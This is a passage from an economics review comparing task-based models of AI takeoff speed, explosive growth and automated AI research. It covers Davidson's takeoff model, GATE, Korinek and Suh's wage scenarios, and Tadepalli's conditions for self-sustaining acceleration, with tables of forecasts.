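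The two figures measure slightly different things. Davidson weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020, and counts the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. He also measures what AI could do, whether or not firms use it. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI can "readily perform" a task if firms could profitably fit AI into their work within a year. It can "readily automate" the task only if there is also enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion a day.

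The time needed to cross the gap is ln(gap)/ln(yearly growth factor). The table gives the result in years for small, middling and large gaps.

| Growth of effective compute | Gap of 100 times | Gap of 10,000 times | Gap of 100 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times a year | 4.0 | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| 5 times a year | 2.9 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 12 times a year | 1.9 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 100 times a year | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

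In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects more than fivefold growth a year while AI crosses the gap, and thinks hundredfold growth is possible.

### Three production functions

The model calculates this growth from three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out these functions. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute in a formula like that of Aghion and colleagues, with σ below 1.

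At each step, the model uses the size of the largest training run to calculate which tasks AI can do in production and research. Part of the output of goods and services pays for more machines and chips. Hardware research makes each operation cheaper, and software research makes algorithms more efficient. The next training run can therefore be larger, so AI can do more tasks. The number of workers and general productivity grow at rates Davidson sets in advance.

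He also assumes that investors "wake up" once AI could readily automate 6 per cent of tasks. The labour and capital devoted to hardware research then grow by 17 per cent a year instead of 4 per cent, and developers quickly use a larger share of the world's chips for the largest training run. In a simple version without any help from AI, effective compute grows about fivefold a year until that share stops rising, then about 2.5-fold a year, and crossing the gap takes about 8 years. More obstacles to investment in the full model lengthen this to 12 years. Letting AI contribute to production and research shortens it to 5.

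AI's contribution to output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Davidson's value converts to about 0.67, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If AI did half of all tasks in unlimited amounts and all workers moved to the other half, output would rise 8-fold with Davidson's value and 2.7-fold with Jones and Tonetti's.

That example leaves out physical capital. In the full model, some tasks need equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI able to do all cognitive work would multiply world output by only about 6 (elsewhere he says 4) if the stock of other capital stayed the same, but would speed up hardware research about 100 times. AI could therefore improve very quickly while the economy grew much more slowly. Research tasks are also slightly easier to automate in the model. By the time AI can readily automate 20 per cent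 of tasks in the economy, it may have automated 40 per cent of those in AI research. Whether such research could keep accelerating by itself depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### The 2023 forecasts

Davidson was very uncertain about the inputs, so he ran the model many times with values drawn at random from the ranges he considered plausible (Monte Carlo analysis). The model's website reports a median of 3.6 years from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, and a median date of 2045 for the latter. The summary of his report gives medians of 2.9 years and 2043. Bio Anchors had a median of 2053.

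Davidson adjusted the results by eye for what the model leaves out. The table compares his own estimates with those in the report's summary.

| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Monte Carlo analysis, years | Davidson's estimate, years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

His range is wider because sudden jumps in AI progress could shorten takeoff, while delays in training and deployment could lengthen it. He described these probabilities as still in flux and not robust.

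Takeoff is faster if full automation is easier to reach. Davidson gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeoff shorter than a year and a 50 per cent chance of one shorter than three years. If AI able to do all cognitive tasks needed only about 10^31 FLOP, he would raise these to 40 and 70 per cent. With a lower requirement, the gap between the training compute needed for partial automation and for full automation would have to be smaller. Developers would also start to cross that gap while the largest training run still used a small fraction of the world's chips, so they could increase that fraction quickly.

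A slower takeoff can still reach full automation earlier. Suppose full automation requires 10^36 FLOP. If that is 10,000 times the compute needed to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, AI can do a fifth of them at 10^32 FLOP and help with research from then on. If it is only 100 times as much, AI doesn't reach that point until 10^34 FLOP. The second takeoff is shorter, but full automation comes later because AI has contributed less to research by then.

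All these results assume that the approach to AI used in 2020 could automate work if given enough compute. The model also leaves out training data. If automating a task requires records of expert work that nobody has collected, or a new kind of algorithm, more chips alone will not be enough.

### How does progress to late 2026 compare?

The inputs to AI have grown faster than Davidson assumed. By early 2025, the research institute Epoch AI had estimated that the physical computing used in the largest training runs was growing 4- to 5-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. Multiplied together, these rates mean that effective compute was growing at least 12-fold a year, while Davidson's simple calculation assumed only 5-fold growth even after investors woke up. At 12-fold a year, crossing his gap would take less than four years without any help from AI. He had assumed that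 algorithms would double in efficiency only every 2.5 years before the wake-up, and said that a more aggressive assumption would bring full automation forward by 2 to 5 years.

It is harder to tell whether AI has reached the 20 per cent mark. In 2023, Davidson inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1 per cent of cognitive tasks, based on estimates that the AI market was worth $10–100 billion. In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of more than $105 billion a year, based on *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters) and *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times). That is about 0.2 per cent of the roughly $50 trillion that workers earn worldwide. But revenue may greatly understate what AI could do, because customers can pay far less for AI than the wages it might replace, and many firms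 have yet to adopt it.

Automation may be further along inside AI companies, as Davidson expected. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is not an estimate of the share of research tasks that AI could readily automate.

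### GATE: choosing how much to invest

Davidson decides in advance how quickly spending on AI rises. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI whose name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, instead calculates how much would be worth spending. It has three modules:

- The AI development module turns spending on chips, chip factories and research into effective compute.
- The automation module uses the compute for training and running AI to calculate which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for each.
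- The macroeconomic module combines human and AI work with capital to produce output, which people can consume or invest in AI and other capital.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. In the default version of the model, the planner knows the future and displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks.

In the default simulation in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, and it exceeds 30 per cent a year when AI has automated 50 to 70 per cent.

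They then add three frictions. AI developers receive only part of the benefit of their research, investors see a 50 per cent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 per cent of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three frictions, growth is 12 per cent when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks, which is about the highest rate East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

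Growth at a given automated share depends heavily on how quickly the economy reached that share, so it can be fast even when people still do most tasks. With GATE's default σ of about 0.61, if AI did 30 per cent of labour tasks in unlimited amounts and all workers moved to the rest, the combined output of all labour tasks would rise about 2.5-fold. Spread over five years, that is 20 per cent growth a year, but over 50 years it is only 1.8 per cent a year. This calculation leaves out other capital.

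In GATE, it gets there quickly because the planner invests so much. In the simulations, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project was a $500 billion commitment. Adding the first two frictions lowers the initial investment only to about 15 per cent of world output. Potlogea and Ho take the gap between simulated and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but acknowledge that investors may see problems the model omits. They also call the model's default forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely".

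This mismatch weakens the growth forecasts as well as the dates. If people invest much less than the planner would, automation takes longer, and growth is lower at the point when AI has automated 30 or 40 per cent of tasks. In its guide to GATE, Epoch AI says the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts. It considers the model most useful for broad patterns, and warns that some unintuitive results may come from errors in the program that searches for the best investment plan.

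The economist Ben Golub reviewed GATE for Epoch AI. He praised its distinction between better algorithms, which improve every chip already in use, and better hardware, which improves only new chips. He mainly criticized the model for keeping σ constant. AI that now does routine work and makes experienced staff more valuable might later manage or replace those same staff. If σ changed over time, growth could be faster or slower than in the simulations.

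Golub also suggested testing what would happen if progress in algorithms levelled off instead of continuing exponentially. He asked for a clearer explanation of why a larger model would need less compute to do a task, since companies usually charge more per unit of text for larger models. The relationship between model size and compute matters because the cost of running AI determines how many digital workers the economy can afford.

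### Is there a hardest task?

Davidson's model and the GATE simulations described here lead to full automation because they assume that a finite amount of compute is eventually enough for every task they count. Korinek and Suh (2024) examine that assumption in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank small steps of work by how much compute a machine needs to perform them. Adding two numbers takes one operation, while walking over uneven ground takes a great many, in line with Moravec's paradox.

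These steps are much smaller than the tasks in a job description, and the list of steps is fixed, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. Even writing instructions for an AI system consists of steps already on the list, such as deciding what one wants and judging the answer.

In the model, machines can do every step below a certain level of complexity, and this level rises exponentially with advances in computing. The outcome depends on the most complex steps, which form the upper tail of the distribution. The paper compares cases with and without an upper limit on complexity.

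If there is no upper limit, they assume that the fraction of tasks more complex than I is I^(−λ), known as a Pareto distribution. Each doubling of the level that machines can reach then automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks. If that level grows at a rate g, the automation rate is

x = λ·g.

This rate is constant, so some tasks always remain. In the business-as-usual scenario, x is 1 per cent a year and σ is 0.5, which gives the familiar long-run growth rate of x/(1 − σ), or 2 per cent.

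If the most complex task has a finite requirement, machines eventually meet it. For this case, Korinek and Suh assume that the number of remaining tasks falls linearly to zero. The automation rate is then 1 divided by the number of years left, or 5 per cent a year with 20 years to go, 10 per cent with 10 and 50 per cent with two. The table shows their four scenarios.

| Scenario | Upper tail | Growth | Wages |
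|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No limit | About 2% a year | Keep rising |
| Full automation in 20 years | Limit | 18% a year in the long run | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Full automation in 5 years | Limit | 18% a year, starting sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Mixture of the two | Rapid automation, then slower | Collapse, then recover after about 9 years |

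The 18 per cent is based on numbers that Korinek and Suh chose rather than measured. They assume that once machines can do everything, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, of which a fifth replaces worn-out capital. With less productive machines, full automation would bring slower growth.

Wages can collapse before full automation because labour can stop being scarce while some tasks still require workers. This happens once each remaining task receives as much labour as each automated task receives capital. With ten units of capital for every unit of labour, machines reach that point when they can do 91 per cent of tasks. Workers then compete with machines on automated tasks, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. In the burst scenario, enough capital later accumulates to make labour scarce again.

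Even when some tasks always need people, wages can collapse if the tail is too thin. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages grow faster as x rises to 9 per cent a year, because people and machines together produce more. Above 9 per cent, capital cannot keep up with automation and wage growth slows. Above 18 per cent, wages eventually collapse, although automation is never complete. These thresholds would be lower if people saved less.

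Scarce natural resources make the outcome worse for workers. When 10 per cent of income goes to minerals or other fixed resources, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. Capital cannot keep pace with automation because each additional machine has fewer resources to work with.

Korinek and Suh say the human brain's finite computing power is a reason to expect an upper limit on the complexity of the tasks people do. But society may keep some work for people even when machines can do it. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. A lasting refusal to automate a task has the same effect on economic growth and wages as the task being too complex for machines.

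Early data would be of little help in predicting how quickly the last tasks will be automated, as with Jones and Tonetti's three long-run cases. Suppose one economy automates a constant 5 per cent of its remaining tasks a year, while another automates the same number of tasks each year and finishes in 20 years. After five years, the first has 78 per cent of its tasks left and the second 75 per cent, a difference well within the likely error of the estimates made so far. After 20 years, the first has 37 per cent left and the second has none.

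## Can automating AI research make progress speed itself up?

AI research also consists of tasks, such as choosing an experiment, writing the code for it and interpreting the results. If AI systems take over some of these tasks, they can help build better systems, which can then take over more of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this as a growing research workforce that keeps producing better additions to itself.

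A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate. Better chips have long helped engineers design the next chips, but ideas also get harder to find. For example, AI developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once. Progress speeds itself up only if AI adds enough research to more than offset the growing difficulty.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model includes the feedback from automated AI research to faster progress, but it also lets spending on chips rise. To separate the two effects, one can hold the number of chips and researchers fixed and ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating.

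### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, answers this question by applying the task model of Aghion and colleagues to AI research, with compute in place of capital. In his model, AI can improve in capability or efficiency. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of research work that a unit of compute does on those tasks. If an AI system already writes code and starts to write better code at the same cost, it has become more efficient but not more capable.

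Earlier models of AI research combined the number of researchers and their ability into a single number, so enough copies of a weak researcher could always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In a task-based model, extra copies of an AI system do not help with a task that none of them can do.

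The tasks left to people therefore put a ceiling on research output. As a multiple of what the staff would produce without AI, the ceiling is

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

This is the multiplier on labour, C, from the model of the whole economy. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, the value in GATE, because nobody has estimated it for research tasks. The ceiling is then about 6 when AI can do half of the tasks and 366 when it can do 90 per cent.

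Research output reaches the ceiling only if compute is unlimited. The table gives the output Tadepalli's formula implies for finite amounts of compute, again as a multiple of what the staff would produce alone. The first column gives AI labour as an equivalent number of human researchers.

| AI labour per human researcher | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
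| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | about 134,000 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, increasing AI labour from 10 to 1,000 units per researcher raises output by only about a third, because people cannot keep up with the other half. With 10 units of AI labour per researcher, automating 99 per cent of tasks instead of 90 per cent adds almost nothing to output, because the same compute has to cover more tasks and output per researcher cannot exceed the combined work of one person and 10 units of AI labour.

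### The two conditions

Tadepalli's equation for progress in AI technology, A, is the earlier equation for ideas with one addition:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^φ.

The growth rate of A is δR^λ/A^(1−φ), where R is research output, δ is a constant, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent 1 − φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η per cent and shrinks the share of tasks left to people by μ per cent. In the long run, research output rises by either η or μ/(1 − σ) per cent, whichever is smaller. With compute and staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

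- **Efficiency:** λ·η > 1 − φ. The supply of AI labour grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research.
- **Capability:** λ·μ/(1 − σ) > 1 − φ. The ceiling set by human tasks rises fast enough to do the same.

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, the tasks still left to humans slow research down, as in Baumol's cost disease. In the opposite case, a nearly fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they are the only source of additional AI researchers when the number of chips is fixed.

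The share of tasks left to people never reaches zero, as in one of Jones and Tonetti's long-run cases, but progress can still accelerate until A becomes infinite in finite time.

### Have both improved fast enough?

Tadepalli tests the conditions using the recent growth of AI companies. Since late 2022, staff numbers at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. He assumes that progress was roughly steady over this period, which would mean that the growth in staff was just enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. If efficiency improves by more than 2.4-fold a year, AI labour running on a fixed number of chips can replace that growth in staff.

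He estimates that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year. In logarithms, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and staff by 0.86. He calls the ratio of the two, 1.07, the efficiency returns, which must exceed 1 for the condition to hold.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers it from the time horizon measured by the AI evaluation organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon, and that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, which Korinek and Suh used for the complexity of tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon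 automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work.

He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in the horizon to better software and the rest to more compute. He counts only the software part because the model holds compute fixed. The share of research tasks left to people would then fall by almost 70 per cent a year, compared with Jones and Tonetti's 1.7 per cent for US business. The ceiling on research output would rise nearly 20-fold a year, more than the 2.4-fold needed.

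Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from ranges based on the published evidence.

| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Draws in which the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli says that the 49 per cent is the share of draws in which an intelligence explosion occurs, not the probability of one. His more robust result is that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the limit, since its returns are lower in 80 per cent of draws. At the baseline, a fall of about 6 per cent in the efficiency returns would prevent self-sustaining acceleration.

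The margin is so small that the result depends on how he combines the evidence on efficiency. He gives half the weight to an estimate based on the prices of openly available models and one sixth to each of three others. Giving all four the same weight would lower the efficiency returns to 0.92, and the condition would no longer hold.

The evidence on capability has a different weakness, which is the narrow range of tasks behind it. Tadepalli's main estimate of how task lengths are distributed uses only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took people 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, unlike much real research. But the capability returns could fall a long way before the condition failed. With other inputs at their baseline values, they would still be about 1.4 under the lowest distribution estimate he considers, or with σ at zero.

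### Experiments still need chips

AI research also needs compute to test new ideas, and Tadepalli's model leaves this out. A company with a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips could not run a thousand times as many experiments of the same size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

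Including experiments could change Tadepalli's result. If compute for experiments counts as a research input, total research input has grown by about 1.15 log units a year, faster than staff numbers, and the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.8. Tadepalli uses this faster growth as the upper end of his range, but the model still has no separate limit on the number of experiments.

It is also unclear how well additional researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments. In an earlier study, Whitfill and Wu estimated that the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is 2.58 when compute means all research compute, but about zero when it means experiments as large as the biggest training runs. Extra AI researchers would be of little use without more chips if the elasticity is zero, but could largely make up for the missing experiments if it is 2.58.

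Some improvements in algorithms may help only in larger training runs. In one of four estimates, Tadepalli separates these from improvements that work at any scale, and finds that those that work at any scale raised efficiency only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 9 per cent a year. If these were the only gains available with fixed compute, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1 and progress would slow down.

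The value of λ may also change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard models assume doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. This may be reasonable for a company that grows from 1,000 to 2,000 staff, but it is much less certain for a jump to a million AI researchers, who would need a million useful things to do at once. Epoch AI still thinks automating research would probably lead to explosive progress, but argues that past data do not justify extrapolating so far.

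Tadepalli's model may be too pessimistic because it leaves out exceptional research judgement. If AI became much better than the best people at choosing what to study, it could learn more from each experiment. In the model, this only makes AI more efficient at one task. Tadepalli notes that other forecasts rely heavily on such judgement.

### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

In 2025, Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors, applied the bottleneck argument to research. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), he argued that research steps that are hard to improve will limit how much AI can speed up the production of ideas. If coding takes half the time on a project, even instant coding would only double the speed, as with the infinitely fast reaper.

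In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion because automation keeps advancing in their model. They find that explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This is compatible with Jones's argument. Instant coding has a limited effect while people still choose and interpret the experiments, but the limit rises if AI does those tasks too. The remaining disagreement is about whether AI will quickly take over the hardest research tasks.

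Davidson and colleagues also model how progress in one sector speeds up research in another. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either software or hardware increases the yearly improvements in that sector by 0.8 per cent and in the other by 0.3 per cent (the numbers are invented). If only software improves, its yearly improvements grow more slowly than its level, so its percentage growth rate falls. If both improve by 1 per cent, the yearly improvements in each rise by 1.1 per cent, so their percentage growth rates rise.

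With more sectors, the same test uses a table of all these effects. Growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is above 1. The loops can also run through the economy, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, where extra output pays for more research.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. The simulation assumes that AI already does all software research, so the six years exclude the time needed to reach that stage. It also lets spending on research grow with output, while Tadepalli holds compute and staff fixed.

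Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration. The odds are about 50 per cent for better software alone, 65 per cent for AI that improves chip technology and 80 per cent for AI that expands chip production. These figures are judgements, not results of a calibrated model, and they assume that AI research is already automated. The chip loops would probably take longer to have an effect, since companies have to build factories and equipment as well as write code.

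More automation could also change the kind of research that companies choose to do. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas but helps competitors replace each invention sooner. Under some conditions, companies therefore pursue more radical ideas at first and switch to smaller improvements once AI does enough of the research. Progress may still speed up because inventions arrive more often, but it does not always increase in proportion to research output.

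### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues look at the strength of the feedback today. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation follows the loop once:

- Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about 4.5 points.
- If each point made AI research 15 per cent more productive, 4.5 points would roughly double research output.
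- Their estimate of the returns to research is 1, close to Tadepalli's 1.07, so doubling research output eventually doubles the efficiency of algorithms again.

Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each point on the index raised research productivity by more than 15 per cent. To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the earlier model gave no clear benefit, and take the later model's benefit from a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is well below the threshold.

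They think 9 per cent is probably too high. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, and because research also needs compute, faster work by staff raises research output less than proportionally. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, which makes the comparison even rougher.

But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the gain over those last four would be about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do not have data detailed enough to check this, but they expect the effect of each point to be increasing.

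The threshold is uncertain too. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the feedback would already be strong enough. If research inputs are now growing faster than they assume, the threshold would be higher. Their conclusion that the feedback is not yet strong enough is reasonable for their central numbers, but the data cannot establish it firmly.

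It does not contradict Tadepalli's result either. His conditions describe what happens eventually, when AI does nearly all research tasks, if capability and efficiency continue to improve as they have. The feedback can be weak while people still do most of the research, then become strong enough later.

The feedback from AI to AI research may also strengthen for only some kinds of work. AI may be most useful for improvements that are easy to check, such as making code run faster. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, such improvements can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until some other part of training becomes the bottleneck.

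### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

The two companies have published several figures on how AI affects their own research. Cunningham and colleagues collect these from 2026:

- Anthropic reported that the code its engineers merged each day, measured in lines per engineer, rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.
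- OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

All of these figures are self-reported, and the companies have a commercial interest in showing that their systems are useful. The figures also measure different things, and more lines of code do not necessarily lead to more discoveries. Since a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, OpenAI's must have been 1 per cent or less before it grew 100-fold, and it could still be small. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, much less than the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey.

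The figure closest to what Tadepalli's model requires is the share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads", which was 26 per cent in August, according to Anthropic. Tadepalli says the company divided its research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far each was automated. He could not use the results because Anthropic published only the totals.

The totals allow a rough check if we treat the work that Claude leads as the automated share. On that assumption, the share left to people fell from about 99 to 74 per cent in six months. With growing compute included, METR's time horizons imply a much faster fall, to about 28 per cent. Using Anthropic's rate with Tadepalli's other inputs lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

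This check could understate Claude's capability, because Claude may be able to do tasks that staff have not yet handed over, or overstate it, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads. Six months is also too short to establish a trend. Still, the check suggests that time horizons on well-defined tasks may greatly exaggerate how quickly AI is taking over real research.

Neither company has published what share of its research budget it spends on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues want this figure because, if a company spends its budget efficiently, the share shows how much additional AI labour would raise research output. If running AI accounts for 5 per cent of the budget, for example, 10 per cent more AI labour would raise research output by only about 0.5 per cent.

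## Why do similar models forecast such different growth, and what do recent data show?

The task-based models compared here produce forecasts of AI's effect on growth that range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year to 23 per cent growth of world output in 2027. The models differ mainly in how many tasks AI takes over in a given time and how much AI labour the economy can supply for those tasks.

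### Two estimates from one formula

The lowest forecast comes from Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He uses Hulten's theorem, which, like the growth accounting for steam, multiplies an improvement by its share of costs. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, write his calculation as a product of four numbers:

TFP gain over ten years = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs.

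The forecasts differ because the models use the same formula with different numbers. The last column of the table below shows what Acemoglu's ten-year gain of 0.7 per cent would become if only that row changed.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
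| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 0.7% |

Together, the three changes raise the gain to 6.8 per cent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year instead of 0.07. The change in the first row accounts for about half of the difference when measured in logarithms.

That row is also the weakest part of Aghion and Bunel's case. The 60 per cent comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, while two studies of tasks put the share at just under 20 per cent. Their second change is better founded, because the 23 per cent it replaces comes from a study of computer vision at current costs, and using that figure for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, the same study implies about 50 per cent after ten years. Accepting the second and third changes but not the first gives about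 0.23 points a year.

Aghion and Bunel also estimate that AI would add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched the US computing boom around 2000, and 1.3 points if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s. They expect this boost to end once firms have adopted AI, unless AI also speeds up research. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) estimate the gains separately for 65 US industries and conclude that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year over the next decade.

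### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Result | σ | Source of the automation rate | Do more chips add AI workers? | Do freed workers move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points of TFP a year | Not in the formula | Studies of tasks and costs | No | Not in the formula |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points of TFP a year | Not in the formula | The same kinds of study, with higher values | No | Not in the formula |
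| Jones and Tonetti, past continues | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 | 0.3 | US business since 1950 | Only as part of capital in general | Yes |
| Jones and Tonetti, machines improve like computers | Growth of nearly 10% by 2040 | 0.3 | US computer industry since 1987 | Only as part of capital in general | Yes |
| GATE, default | Growth of 23% in 2027 | About 0.61 | Growth of effective compute | Yes | Yes |

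The first two rows omit σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, because it hardly matters when AI makes a small part of the economy somewhat cheaper. Acemoglu's first two numbers imply that AI affects 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years. In a formula that includes σ, his cost savings on those tasks would raise output by 0.74 per cent if σ is 0.3 and 0.78 per cent if it is 0.61.

The results also measure different things. Acemoglu estimates everything that AI adds to productivity. Jones and Tonetti compare their simulations with a trend of 2 per cent growth, and past automation produced much of that trend. In their first case, income per person in 2040 is only 3 per cent above trend, an average of about 0.15 percentage points of extra growth a year. But AI could also be responsible for much of the trend itself. Jones raises the possibility that electricity, semiconductors and the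 internet each kept growth from slowing, and that AI will only do the same for a while longer. That contribution would count as a gain from AI under Acemoglu's method but would not appear in a comparison with the trend.

### Which assumption matters most?

The earlier GATE example can show the effect of each assumption separately. In that example, AI did unlimited amounts of 30 per cent of labour tasks, displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, and σ was 0.61. If AI takes ten years to reach that point, the combined output of all labour tasks grows by 9.6 per cent a year. This calculation leaves out research and all other capital, so it is not a forecast.

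| Single change | Growth of output from labour tasks, % a year |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| Displaced workers never move | 5.7 |
| σ is 0.3 | 5.2 |
| AI does only as much of each task as people did before | 2.4 |
| AI takes over 4.6% of labour tasks instead of 30% | 1.2 |

The number of tasks matters most, followed by the supply of AI labour. Jones and Tonetti's two cases, which have the same σ but different rates of machine improvement, show that this rate matters too.

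σ becomes more important as AI takes over more tasks. If AI did 90 per cent of labour tasks in unlimited amounts, their combined output would rise about 27-fold with σ at 0.3 and 366-fold with σ at 0.61. σ also affects whether growth eventually explodes. GATE's value of 0.61 would raise Φ, Jones and Tonetti's index of increasing returns, from about 1.0 to 1.6 even if automation continued at its past rate. Growth would then explode in the end, but at first it would rise only from 2 per cent to about 2.06 per cent in a year. Economists who disagree about the next decade are therefore mostly disagreeing about the pace of automation, whatever they think of σ.

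### The case for explosive growth

The main argument for explosive growth is that people can produce AI workers much faster than human workers. Potlogea and Ho attribute this argument to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). A richer economy does not automatically have more people, but it can buy more chips. If AI can replace human labour, the economy can spend extra output on more AI workers, who produce more output. Doubling both the workers and their equipment doubles output even with the same technology. If some of the new workers do research, technology improves too, so output more than doubles. These increasing returns to scale can make the growth rate keep rising.

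Growth could be explosive even without increasing returns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that $100 of equipment, including chips, produces $100 of output a year with no human help. If people invest 40 per cent of output and 10 per cent of the equipment wears out each year, the stock of equipment and output both grow by 30 per cent a year. The example only works if AI can do every essential task, including making the chips and generating the electricity.

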